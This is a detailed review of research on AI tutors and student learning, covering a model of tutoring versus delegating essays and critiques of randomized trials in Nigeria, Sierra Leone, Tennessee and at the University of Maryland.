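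Study time may matter too. Middlebury students used nearly all of their study time, and nobody in Berlin could leave early. In the fraction experiments, participants were paid a flat fee and could copy an answer and move on. A fixed study period removes the temptation to finish early, but the Nottingham result shows that it does not guarantee a gain.

The comparison groups also had very different resources. Berlin students without the tutor had 25 minutes to read seven pages and could not take notes, highlight or search the web. Many must have finished early, while students with the tutor had something useful to do with the remaining time. In the fraction experiments, the comparison group got the correct solution after every mistake, which is much of what a tutor provides. But differences between the comparison groups cannot fully explain the different results, because students without AI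 could use the web both at Middlebury and in Nottingham, and a gain appeared only at Middlebury.

A delay before the test could change any of these results. The Berlin and fraction tests came within minutes. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions, and Contractor and Reyes report that the AI group did no better or worse on a test straight afterwards. A week later the AI group was ahead by 0.41 SD at modifying code, a difference of borderline statistical significance. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* describes an essay experiment with 50 undergraduates. Fourteen days later, those who had used a language model scored 6.50 on an essay written without it, against 6.23 for the rest. The plausible range for the difference runs from 1.1 points worse to 1.6 points better, so the effect could be anything from a moderate loss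 to a moderate gain.

### A model of research and writing

Contractor and Reyes offer a model that can produce gains and losses from the same chatbot. A student has an essay to write and a topic to learn, and chooses how much effort to put into research, r, and into writing, w. Research here means reading and searching. Both kinds of effort produce knowledge, K. The quality of the essay, Q, depends on the writing and on what the student knows. Without AI:

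K = θr × r + θw × w

Q = w + φ × K

Here θr and θw are the knowledge that one unit of research and one unit of writing produce, and φ is how much the student's knowledge improves the essay. The student values each unit of knowledge at ωK and each unit of essay quality at ωQ. Effort has a cost that rises ever more steeply, and a larger μ makes it cheaper. The student picks r and w to get the highest value of:

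ωK × K + ωQ × Q − (r² + w²) ÷ (2 × μ)

AI can change this in two ways. Used as a tutor, it makes research more productive, raising θr to θr + τ. Used for delegation, it supplies a finished essay of some fixed quality, and then nothing the student writes or knows makes the essay any better. A student who writes the essay does best with:

r = μ × (ωK + φ × ωQ) × (θr + τ)

w = μ × [(ωK + φ × ωQ) × θw + ωQ]

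For a student who delegates, the reward for essay quality drops out of both decisions:

r = μ × ωK × (θr + τ)

w = μ × ωK × θw

This student still values knowledge, so they make some effort and may take notes or organize ideas. In every case, knowledge equals (θr + τ) × r + θw × w.

Contractor and Reyes draw their own illustration with every parameter except τ set to 1. Without AI, research effort is then (1 + 1) × 1 = 2 and writing effort is (1 + 1) × 1 + 1 = 3, which gives knowledge of 5. Now let tutoring raise the return to research by half, so that τ = 0.5:

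| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tutoring | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Delegation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tutoring and delegation | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

With tutoring, each unit of research yields 1.5 units of knowledge instead of 1. This makes research more worthwhile, so the student does 3 units instead of 2. Research alone therefore produces 4.5 units of knowledge, up from 2. With delegation, the student writes less. She also reads less, because understanding the topic better no longer improves the essay.

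A student who uses the AI both for tutoring and to write her essay learns 1.75 units less than she would without AI. Tutoring would have added 2.5 units if she had written the essay herself. Delegating the essay removes 1.25 units of that gain, plus 3 units she would have learned without AI. In this example, the AI would have to double the return to research for a student who delegates to learn as much as one without AI.

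It can still make sense for the student to delegate. Without tutoring, her own essay would have a quality of 8, but she would hand in an AI essay with a quality as low as 5.5 because it saves her effort. She will accept an even worse essay if she values free time or cares less about the subject. We should therefore expect more delegation in a course where only the submitted work counts than at Middlebury, where correct test answers also earned tickets.

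The average effect on a class depends on how many students delegate. If every student had the values in this example and the same tutoring gain, access to AI would raise average knowledge as long as fewer than about 59 percent delegated. The parameters are invented, so the exact figure means little, but the example shows how the same chatbot could help one class and harm another.

The model fits the Middlebury results partly because Contractor and Reyes built it to explain them. In the model, both tutoring and delegation lower the share of effort that goes into writing, and students with AI did spend a smaller share of their time on writing. This is only a weak check on consistency, because time spent is not the same as effort. The model also leaves out wrong answers and any lasting change in a student's willingness to persist. Its main claim, which experiments can test, is that students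 should learn more from the same AI when they use it as a tutor than when they delegate to it.

### Pushing students towards better use

The cleanest test gives everyone the same AI and randomly assigns some people to be pushed towards a particular way of using it. Contractor and Reyes count six such experiments, four of which found that the push raised later unassisted scores. One is the Turkish trial, where they estimate GPT Tutor's advantage over GPT Base at 0.18 SD.

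Hou and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect. They had 95 undergraduates review unfamiliar construction engineering material with lecture slides, an AI assistant, or the same assistant and a structured sequence of prompts to follow. Compared with the slides, the assistant alone made almost no difference (0.09 SD), while the assistant with the prompts added 0.86 SD. With about 32 students per group, chance alone typically moves such a comparison by about 0.25 SD. The prompts very probably helped, but the true benefit could be half as large.

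Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, tested 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools. The pupils studied two passages by questioning a language model, taking notes, or doing both, and took tests three days later. They remembered and understood more when they took notes, with or without the model, than when they used the model alone. Contractor and Reyes estimate that adding notes to the model raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Kreijkes and colleagues did not include a group that only read the passages, partly because they had too few pupils and partly because they assumed that almost any activity beats passive reading. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether the model on its own helped or hurt.

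*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested emailed advice in a compulsory econometrics course at a Chilean university. All students could use a version of ChatGPT that Gallegos had set up with material from earlier years of the course. Before the midterm exam, a random third of them got emails encouraging them to try it. The emails raised the share who had used it by 11 percentage points, from about half, but barely changed midterm grades (+0.05 SD). Before the final exam, Gallegos randomized the students again and sent half of them emails on how to use it. These emails recommended working step by step as with a tutor, supplied prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and urged students to check the answers. They raised final exam grades by 0.22 SD and the pass rate by 13 percentage points.

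Gallegos's conclusion that guidance matters more than adoption is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. The two effects differ by 0.165 SD, only about 1.1 standard errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The guidance emails also raised use of the tool by 11 points, as the encouragement had done, and students could follow some of the advice, such as doing more practice questions, without any AI. The clearest finding is that the emails helped, even though 35 percent of the students not meant to get the guidance saw it anyway. The experiment does not show that AI helped compared with no AI, because about 95 percent of the comparison group already studied with some AI tool.

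Only the Munich and Nottingham experiments showed no benefit. In Munich, students learned no more with Iris, which was designed to guide them towards the answer, than with plain ChatGPT. In Nottingham, students given written advice pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not rise. That result fits poorly with the delegation account, which predicts that students who copy less will learn more. The advice may have reduced copying without leading students to do much else instead.

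The Berlin experiment also belongs here, although Contractor and Reyes do not include it in their six. Making students wait ten minutes is another way to push them towards a particular kind of use, and it seems to have backfired.

These experiments suggest that giving students something extra to do helps, such as taking notes, following a sequence of prompts or answering practice questions. Restrictions have worked less well. Iris and the ten-minute wait brought no benefit, and the restricted tutor that did better, GPT Tutor, also had correct solutions to work from. Seven experiments are too few to establish this pattern, which is also easier to see once the results are known. But the pattern would make sense if learning depends on what students do, because a restriction only removes one thing they might do.

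### Students who chose their own way

Researchers can also compare students who chose to use the same AI in different ways. Such comparisons appear to strongly support the delegation account. At Middlebury, a research assistant read the chat records of students who had used ChatGPT and found that 46 had used it only for help such as explanations, 7 had only delegated, and 20 had done both. The 7 who had only delegated handed in essays 1.50 SD better than the comparison group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were 0.14 SD worse than that group's and their test scores were 0.24 SD lower. Students who had asked for explanations were still 0.24 SD ahead on the test.

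Only seven students were classed as delegators, so their test result is compatible with a large loss or a sizeable gain. It is also uncertain which students belong in that group. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model label the same conversations, it classed 18 students as delegators. The groups also differed before the session, when the seven delegators answered 43 percent of the questions on their topic correctly and the students who went on to ask for explanations answered 27 percent correctly.

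The larger problem is that people who delegate may learn less for other reasons. Suppose two students in the model have an AI that raises the return to research by half and can write an essay of quality 6. One values knowledge at 1, writes her own essay and ends up with 7.5 units of knowledge. The other values it at 0.5, delegates and ends up with about 1.6, which is 5.9 units less. But he cares less about the topic and works less hard, so he would have reached only 5.9 units even if he had written his own essay. Delegation therefore reduced his knowledge by about 4.3 units, and a comparison of the two students would overstate that effect by more than a third.

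The same caution applies to the Nottingham study and the fraction experiments. In Nottingham, students who copied and pasted heavily scored below the average of the group without AI. In the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it. The 61 percent who mainly wanted answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who wanted hints or clarification solved 76 percent. The two groups had done about equally well on the pre-test, but this is weak evidence that they were equal in ability, because three easy problems are a poor guide to who will manage hard ones or keep trying.

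The people who ignored the AI solved 89 percent of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77 percent. Both groups had worked through the same problems without AI help, so the difference can hardly be an effect of the AI. Most likely, those who ignored it were better at fractions or more determined to do the work themselves.

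## Trials in schools over weeks, terms and years

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the study time and make sure students open the tool, but in a school, an AI tutor either takes time from other lessons or adds to the school day, teachers decide how to use it, and students can ignore it for weeks. Several research teams have run randomized trials under these conditions, with estimates ranging from no detectable gain to a little over a third of a standard deviation. Readers need to know what the comparison students were doing during a trial before they can credit a gain to the AI.

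### Extra lessons in Nigeria

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) evaluated an after-school English program at nine public schools in Benin City. For six weeks in June and July 2024, students aged about 15 attended two 90-minute sessions a week. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free general-purpose chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. The teacher gave the class an opening prompt on a topic from the national curriculum, worded so that Copilot would act as a tutor and not just supply answers. Students then typed what they liked, while the teacher walked around and kept them on task.

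About half of the eligible students signed up. A lottery gave 657 of them a place and left 671 without one. Those with a place attended 72 percent of the sessions on average, or about 13 hours. The comparison group had its normal classes and no extra sessions.

For the trial, experts wrote a multiple-choice test based on the curriculum, which students took on paper. The program raised scores on the English questions by 0.24 SD. The more widely quoted figure of 0.31 SD is for the whole test, which also covered digital skills and AI, some of which students could learn just by using Copilot. The program also raised scores by 0.21 SD on the regular third-term English exam, which was run by the schools and covered far more than the program's topics, so the benefit was not confined to a test written around the program.

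Students who get 13 more hours of English should learn more English even without a chatbot. De Simone and colleagues compared an after-school program with no after-school program, so their trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra time. They doubt that extra time with a teacher explains the whole gain, because human tutoring does little unless the groups are very small. But the students also spent those hours reading, writing and doing exercises, which might have helped them just as much from a workbook. De Simone and colleagues suggest that later trials add groups to separate the two effects. Their comparison is the one a ministry needs when deciding whether to pay about $48 a student for the program, but it doesn't show whether a school should buy computers or books.

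*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in Ghana with a milder version of the same problem. Some of the roughly 500 students got a phone for an hour a week during study hall to practise mathematics with an AI tutor on WhatsApp. Both groups had identical classes. The hour did not lengthen the school day, but it gave the tutored students extra mathematics, so the reported gain of 0.36 SD includes the effect of that extra time.

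Missing test scores are a further weakness of the Nigerian trial. Only 64 percent of students with a place in the program took the final test, compared with 50 percent of those without a place. This difference would make the program look more effective than it was if it mainly kept keen students coming to the test, or less effective if it mainly kept struggling students coming.

A common check for missing scores assumes the worst case by removing the highest scores from the group with more test-takers until both groups have the same share left. Here that means dropping the top 22 percent of the program group. De Simone and colleagues report that the gain stayed positive and statistically significant. This is surprising because, if scores follow a bell curve, dropping the top 22 percent lowers a group's average by about 0.38 SD, which is more than the whole gain. They may have used a finer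 version of the check, but the simplest version would leave no clear effect. The school exam has the same problem, because its analysis also covers only about 650 students. San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the paper for the World Bank by rerunning the code, and they reproduced every table and figure. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't address the missing scores.

The result also depends heavily on one school, which had a third of the program's places. Without it, the gain on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and does not by itself halve it. Either the program worked unusually well at that school or the gain there was high by chance.

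Their projection for a full school year deserves much less trust than the trial itself. They estimate a gain of 0.031 SD for each day attended and multiply it by the 72 sessions that fit into 36 weeks:

72 × 0.031 ≈ 2.23 SD

This would exceed even the 2 SD that Bloom's students reported for human tutoring, an effect much larger than later trials have found. It assumes that the seventy-second session teaches as much as each of the first twelve did.

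### Equal lesson time in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that came closer to keeping teaching time equal. It took place in late 2025 at 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions and rarely gives solutions. Their teachers were to use it in two of the four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classrooms had their usual lessons. All the teachers had taken the same one-day training before they learned which classrooms would get Gemini, so any difference between the groups can't be due to the training.

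Google was testing its own product, but the researchers registered their analysis in advance and hired Oxford MeasurEd, an assessment consultancy, to write and run the tests. Oxford MeasurEd scored the papers without knowing which students had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered what the classes studied during those weeks, and the other half covered broader or earlier material.

After adjusting for students' earlier scores, the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 SD higher, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. The adjustment matters because the Gemini classrooms started 0.17 SD behind. Without it, the gain is 0.22 SD, and chance could explain it.

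Of the students who took the first test, 93 percent in the Gemini classrooms and 91 percent in the others also took the last one. In the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public register of trials, the researchers wrote that dropout was unrelated to the treatment, but in their own report they give a statistically significant difference of three percentage points. A difference in dropout that small could hardly produce a gain of 0.26 SD.

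Teaching time may not have been equal. The researchers asked for 12 hours of Gemini use, but Gemini classrooms averaged about 15, and some logged more than 24. The timetable had only three hours of mathematics a week, or 24 hours over the eight weeks. Google and Fab AI also report that several classrooms used Gemini for several hours a week beyond the 90 minutes requested. Some classes therefore probably met for extra sessions, and part of the gain may come from those.

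The Gemini lessons also differed from ordinary ones in ways other than the AI. Students worked in pairs on a tablet or computer, with one typing and the other taking notes. Teachers prepared opening prompts and closed each lesson with a class discussion, and a monitor at every school charged the devices and fixed faults. Google and Fab AI attribute the gain to the whole combination, not to Gemini alone.

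The effect also differed greatly between the grades. In grade 8 the Gemini classrooms gained about 0.35 SD, while in grade 7 they ended up 0.08 SD behind. The grade 7 result comes from only 16 classrooms, too few to establish a loss, but it shows no sign of a benefit either. The estimated effect was also larger for students who started with better mathematics scores, by 0.20 SD for each standard deviation they were ahead.

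Only 5 percent of these students' messages came from conversations aimed at getting a solution, according to another Gemini model that classified them. In the Turkish trial, nearly a third of the opening messages to GPT Base asked for the answer. Guided Learning seldom gave answers, and its students had a teacher in the room and a prepared prompt to start from. Even so, their share of solution-seeking messages was 25 percent in the first week and then fell sharply, much as pasted questions became rarer with GPT Tutor.

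### Converting gains into years of schooling

Both African trials became known for gains expressed in years of schooling. De Simone and colleagues equate 0.24 SD in English with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria, and Google and Fab AI equate their 0.26 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces such figures to a World Bank estimate that students in low- and middle-income countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy per school year. Dividing 0.26 by those two numbers gives 1.7 and 1.2.

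The conversion makes a moderate effect look enormous because students in the countries covered by the estimate learn so little in a year of ordinary schooling. For an American fifth-grader, who gains about 0.40 SD a year, the same 0.26 SD would be about two-thirds of a year's learning. The conversion also compares gains on different kinds of test, since half of the questions in Sierra Leone covered material from the previous eight weeks. It therefore doesn't show that 15 hours with Gemini taught what a school teaches in a year and a half.

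### Two years in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a much longer trial at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. Students at these schools who are behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Remedial students in those grades spent their sessions on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos, and its guarded tutor, Khanmigo. The website used each student's latest test scores to choose exercises at the right level.

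The other grades kept their usual remedial sessions. This made the comparison demanding, because teachers there already used small-group teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, practice software that adapts to the student but has no conversational AI. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups, so neither had more teaching time.

The test was MAP, a commercial mathematics assessment that the district gives to all students three times a year. MAP may slightly favour Khan Academy, because Khan Academy's exercises follow the same four areas, but it was not written for this trial. Start-of-term and end-of-term scores were available for 83 to 84 percent of the records in both groups.

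Students leave the remedial sessions when their scores improve, and about 40 percent of the students in the analysis had left by the last term. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the analysis. If the program worked, more students would score high enough to leave, so counting only those who stayed would exclude students it had helped and make it look less effective.

Over two years, assignment to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 SD per school year. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, but the difference between the years could be due to chance. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year.

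| | Nigeria | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of random assignment | Student | Classroom | Grade within a school |
| Comparison group | No extra sessions | Usual mathematics lessons | Usual remedial sessions |
| Average time on the tool | About 13 hours | About 15 hours | About 6 hours, then 11 in the second year |
| Students with test scores, AI group and comparison group | 64% and 50% | 93% and 91% | 83% and 84% |
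| Test | Written for the trial; also the school exam | Written for the trial by a consultancy | The district's regular test |
| Learning effect | +0.24 SD; +0.21 SD on the school exam | +0.26 SD | +0.06 SD a year; +0.08 SD in the second year |

Students spent almost as much time on the tool in the second Tennessee year as in the African trials, so hours of use can't explain why the Tennessee effect was only a third as large. Differences in the comparison groups and the tests are more likely reasons. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, Gemini was compared with an ordinary whole-class lesson. In Tennessee, the tool was compared with a small group taught by a teacher and, in most schools, other software. The Tennessee trial also used a broad standardized test, on which effects tend to be smaller. By Kraft's scale, the Tennessee effect is ordinary for an education program, and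 the program is cheap, at about $15 per student per year.

### Khan Academy or Khanmigo

In Tennessee, students in the grades chosen by lottery got different exercises, a new method for selecting those exercises, and an AI tutor. Any of these changes could have produced the gain, and the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

Oreopoulos and Low therefore compare their result with what Khan Academy achieves by itself. Eames and colleagues had estimated this by comparing classrooms that practised different amounts, also using MAP scores. They found a gain of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice in a year, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Students in the second Tennessee year practised for an average of 10.8 hours, which leads to a predicted gain without any AI of:

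10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD

10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

Practice alone could explain the measured gain of 0.08 SD, but Khanmigo may also have contributed. The plausible range for the second-year gain runs from about zero to 0.17 SD, which is consistent with the tutor helping or having no effect. Eames and colleagues also found lower returns for weaker students, so a remedial group that reaches the upper part of the range has done better than expected. Either Khanmigo or the supervised daily sessions could be the reason.

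Records from the students who had the program don't show whether Khanmigo helped. Students who mastered more skills per week had higher scores at the end of term, but once Oreopoulos and Low adjusted for skills mastered, chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with higher scores. If Khanmigo helps, it presumably does so by helping students master skills, so this adjustment would remove the benefit it is supposed to detect. Students also chose how much to practise and chat.

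A single lottery changed both the amount of chatting and the hours of practice, so its results can't separate their effects. Dividing the entire gain by the amount of chatting, as in the formula for the effect on users, gives 0.04 SD for each weekly conversation, while dividing it by hours of practice gives 0.007 SD per hour. Each calculation is valid only if that part of the program produced the entire gain.

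A separate experiment in the same district did isolate the AI's effect. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to practice software with or without an AI tutor. Half of each group had to answer three questions in a row correctly on a skill before moving on. Students with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly.

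On a test a week later, students who had both the AI and the three-in-a-row rule showed the clearest gain, mainly on the material they had practised, but even this gain was only marginally significant. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* describes the students as having learned slightly more mathematics. The result fits the shorter experiments, in which AI seemed to help most when students had a specific task to do with it. It also suggests that the AI adds little on its own, at least after a single exercise.

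### What access meant in practice

Khanmigo may have added little in Tennessee because students seldom used it. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to about 100,000 exercise sessions. A school could truthfully have reported near-universal adoption, since 96 percent of these students wrote to Khanmigo at least once. Yet the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the sessions where they had made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

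Most of the messages were short:

| Messages to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be making no effort, or may be responding as intended to a tutor that asks questions. Students' own questions and steps of reasoning are better evidence of thought, and they come to about 24 messages per student over the school year.

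Students wrote little to the tutor even though it was one click away during a compulsory session, with a teacher present and suggested questions on the screen. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no change in how often students wrote. They conclude that the difficulty is getting students to engage, but the records don't show why students wrote so little. Some may have ignored Khanmigo because they could fix the mistake themselves, or because asking a teacher with a group of six was quicker.

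Younger children used another AI tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Each child was supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks, depending on the site. The researchers randomly assigned children to work on the platform alone or in a small group with a human tutor, who encouraged them and dealt with technical problems but didn't teach reading. In one trial, 174 children used the platform in after-school programs, with program staff as tutors. In the other, 181 children used it during the school day, with middle-school students as tutors.

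Both groups had the AI platform, so these trials measure the effect of adding a human tutor and can't show whether the platform itself teaches reading. Scheduled time was about equal, but children with a tutor were meant to spend only half of each session on the platform and the rest on a check-in and a chat about how it went.

Among the children assigned to work alone, 39 percent in the after-school trial and 47 percent in the school-day trial never used the platform. Average use was 2 and 5 minutes a week, while the provider says that benefits begin at about 30 minutes. With a human tutor, average use was 1 minute a week higher after school and 4 minutes higher during the school day, and the children read 71 to 80 percent more stories. These percentages are large only because the starting point was so low. In the after-school trial, having a tutor added about 22 minutes of reading practice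 over the whole program.

Reading scores did not improve. On the commercial tests the districts used, children with a human tutor scored 0.05 SD lower in the after-school trial and 0.13 SD lower in the school-day trial, and chance could easily explain both differences. Test scores were available for 95 percent of the children in the after-school trial and 89 percent in the school-day trial.

### How low take-up limits a trial

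In the school-day trial, the human tutors added only about 98 minutes on the platform over the whole program. If an hour of reading practice raised scores as much as an hour of mathematics practice did in Tennessee, those minutes would raise scores by about 0.01 SD. Given the trial's margin of error, an effect would have to be nearly 0.3 SD to be distinguishable from chance. The lack of a detected gain in reading is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of regular use.

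The same arithmetic applies to any tool that students may ignore. Suppose an AI tutor raises the scores of those who use it properly by 0.30 SD, which would be an excellent result. Software companies often report results for such users, but by a common rule of thumb they are only about 5 percent of the students with access. The average effect of offering the tutor would then be:

0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 SD

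A school that bought the tutor would see almost no change, and researchers running a trial would probably find no effect. Enlarging the trial enough to detect the effect would be expensive, because the number of students needed quadruples when take-up halves. At 5 percent take-up, researchers would need 400 times as many students as they would if everyone used the tutor.

Google and Fab AI estimate the effect of completing the requested 12 hours in Sierra Leone by dividing their overall result, 0.26 SD, by the share of students who completed them, 69 percent. This gives 0.38 SD. The calculation attributes the whole gain to those students, so 0.38 SD is too high if students who stopped sooner, for example at 11 hours, also learned from Gemini.

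Comparing heavy users with everyone else avoids the dilution but abandons random assignment. A 2026 study of Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor, illustrates the problem. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that a school district in Deer Valley, Arizona, made the website available to 6,000 middle-school students for a year. Teachers set the problems and decided which students would use it. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who led the research, compared students who solved at least two problems a week with similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. The regular users scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardized year-end test.

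That is more than the Tennessee trial found, but students who keep up their practice for a year may be more motivated. In the literacy trials, the children who used the platform when left to themselves were already better readers on average. Liu's comparison with similar students reduces this problem only for traits in the school's records, which rarely include motivation.

The usage figures are more informative. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week. Goblins also appeared to reach some English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Liu suspects that they liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which could answer in Spanish and six other languages. But two problems a week is a low bar, and only 6 percent of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, the amount that the reading platform's provider recommends. Whether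 Goblins was unusually good at engaging students or was neglected about as much as other learning websites depends on the threshold used.

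## Trials across whole university courses

Two trials published in autumn 2026 randomly assigned instructors or classes, rather than individual students, for a whole term. At the University of Maryland, grades were about a third of a standard deviation lower in classes with access to an AI study assistant than in classes without it. This apparent effect is surprisingly large, since only about 15 percent of the students who could use the assistant did so. The other trial, across 19 universities, found that AI aids raised exam scores by nearly as much.

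### One assistant for many subjects

Maryland's information technology staff built the Virtual Study Assistant, a chatbot inside the university's course website. According to Barshay, Provost Jennifer King Rice asked Jing Liu, who also led the Goblins study, to test it before the university offered it to all 40,000 students. The results first appeared in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), which Rice co-authored.

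The assistant ran on GPT-4o. When a student asked a question, it searched the materials the instructor had selected, such as slides, readings and video transcripts, and wrote an answer from what it found. It answered directly by default, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer.

The trial's instructors volunteered in response to the University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. The researchers grouped those who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose who in each group would get the assistant. Fifteen of the 30 instructors had it for the autumn term of 2025, and the other 15 taught as usual. The 2,379 students were taking subjects including English, mathematics and biology. Neither instructors nor students had to use the assistant, but instructors who had it received setup guides, suggested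 talking points and a weekly email with usage figures, and their students received links to a guide.

A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues), gives two estimates for final grades. Across all courses, students with access got grades 0.29 SD lower, a gap that would arise by chance less than 10 times in 100. When the analysis included only groups of instructors who taught the same course, the gap was 0.37 SD and the statistical evidence was stronger. Homework scores were either unchanged or lower.

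Students with access were also less active on the course website. In the same-course comparison, they viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD). The largest drop, 0.90 SD, was in recorded participation, which counts discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments. Some loss of page views is harmless, because a student who asks the assistant when an essay is due doesn't need to open the page with the deadline. The same reasoning doesn't apply to submitting assignments, which asking the assistant can't replace.

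First-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, lost more than twice as much in final grades as other students. For most other groups, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found little evidence that the effects differed.

Most students who used the assistant treated it as a source of answers. Of the 3,460 requests the researchers sorted, 73.8 percent sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3 percent concerned practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work. The blog post *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) lists the rest as questions about course logistics (7.6 percent) and requests that were unclear or fitted no category (6.6 percent).

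The largest category of requests is too broad to show how much work students delegated. It includes both requests for an explanation, which were associated with better test scores at Middlebury, and requests for a finished solution, which were common in the Turkish classes that did worse on the exam. All of these requests came from the minority of students who used the assistant.

### Lower grades with little use

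Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, focused on this minority in a critique published that October, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026). Bartanen points out that about 40 percent of users had only one session, most courses had almost no use, and only two instructors ended the term in tutor mode. With so little use, Bartanen would have expected no measurable effect, and argues that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

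The formula for the effect on users shows how strange the result is. If the assistant had lowered grades only through the 15 percent who used it, the loss among them would have been:

−0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −1.9 SD

A loss of that size would move an average student to about the bottom 3 percent of the class. The same division for participation gives −6 SD, which is impossible in practice. A study assistant could not cause effects this large in students who mostly opened it a few times before an exam.

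So either the assistant affected students who never used it, or the two groups of classes differed for some other reason. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* confirms that the findings held for students who had access to the tool but did not use it. L O L G O P reports that an official assistant may have made AI seem more acceptable in the class. Students might then have turned to ChatGPT for work they would otherwise have done themselves. This is possible, but students in the other classes had ChatGPT too, so the assistant's presence alone would have had to change students' habits a great deal in the classes that had it.

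Differences between instructors are a simpler explanation. An instructor who sets twelve online quizzes will record far more participation than one who sets two, whatever the students think of AI. Some instructors also grade more strictly than others teaching the same course. If the lottery gave the assistant to more of the strict graders and fewer of the instructors who set many quizzes, grades and participation would both be lower in the classes with the assistant, among users and non-users alike. This would explain the losses among non-users at least as well as a change in attitudes would.

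The researchers do not seem to have replied publicly to Bartanen, but the later version of their paper is worded more cautiously. Its title refers to "access" to a tutor instead of "tutoring", and its abstract includes the weaker estimate for all courses, which the first abstract left out. Neither abstract mentions that so few students used the assistant. The original paper already contained part of Bartanen's case, including the take-up figures and a warning that the results do not establish the effects of a tutor that offers more guidance.

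Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding back the wider release, and quotes Rice as saying "We don't have clear findings from the study."

### Thousands of students, few instructors

The trial had 2,379 students, but it randomly assigned only 30 instructors. All the students of one instructor share that instructor's grading, quizzes and lectures, so the effect of an unusually strict grader can be averaged out only by adding more instructors, not more students per class.

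Suppose the average grades that instructors give in the same course typically vary by 0.4 SD, purely from strictness and teaching style. With 15 instructors in each group, and no effect of AI at all, chance would typically separate the groups by:

0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.15 SD

A gap of 0.29 SD would then be only about twice what chance typically produces. The figure of 0.4 is invented, but the result would be the same with 80 students per instructor or 800. Grouping instructors by course removes differences between courses, such as between an easy introductory class and a hard laboratory one, but not differences between the instructors themselves. The same-course comparison matches classes more closely but uses fewer instructors, so one unusual instructor affects the result more.

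In an experiment at UMass Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas and two colleagues compared two back-to-back sections of one antitrust course. They encouraged the 29 students in one section to use AI with structured guidance and barred the 28 in the other from using it. Exam scores did not measurably differ. But with only one section in each group, the smallest possible number of clusters, stronger students in the section without AI could easily have hidden a benefit.

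Losing instructors harms a small trial more than losing a few students. A conference announcement, EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, says the Maryland study had over 40 instructors and 3,000 students, well above the 30 and 2,379 in the paper. Some instructors may have dropped out before random assignment, which would not bias the comparison. If they left after learning whether they would get the assistant, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

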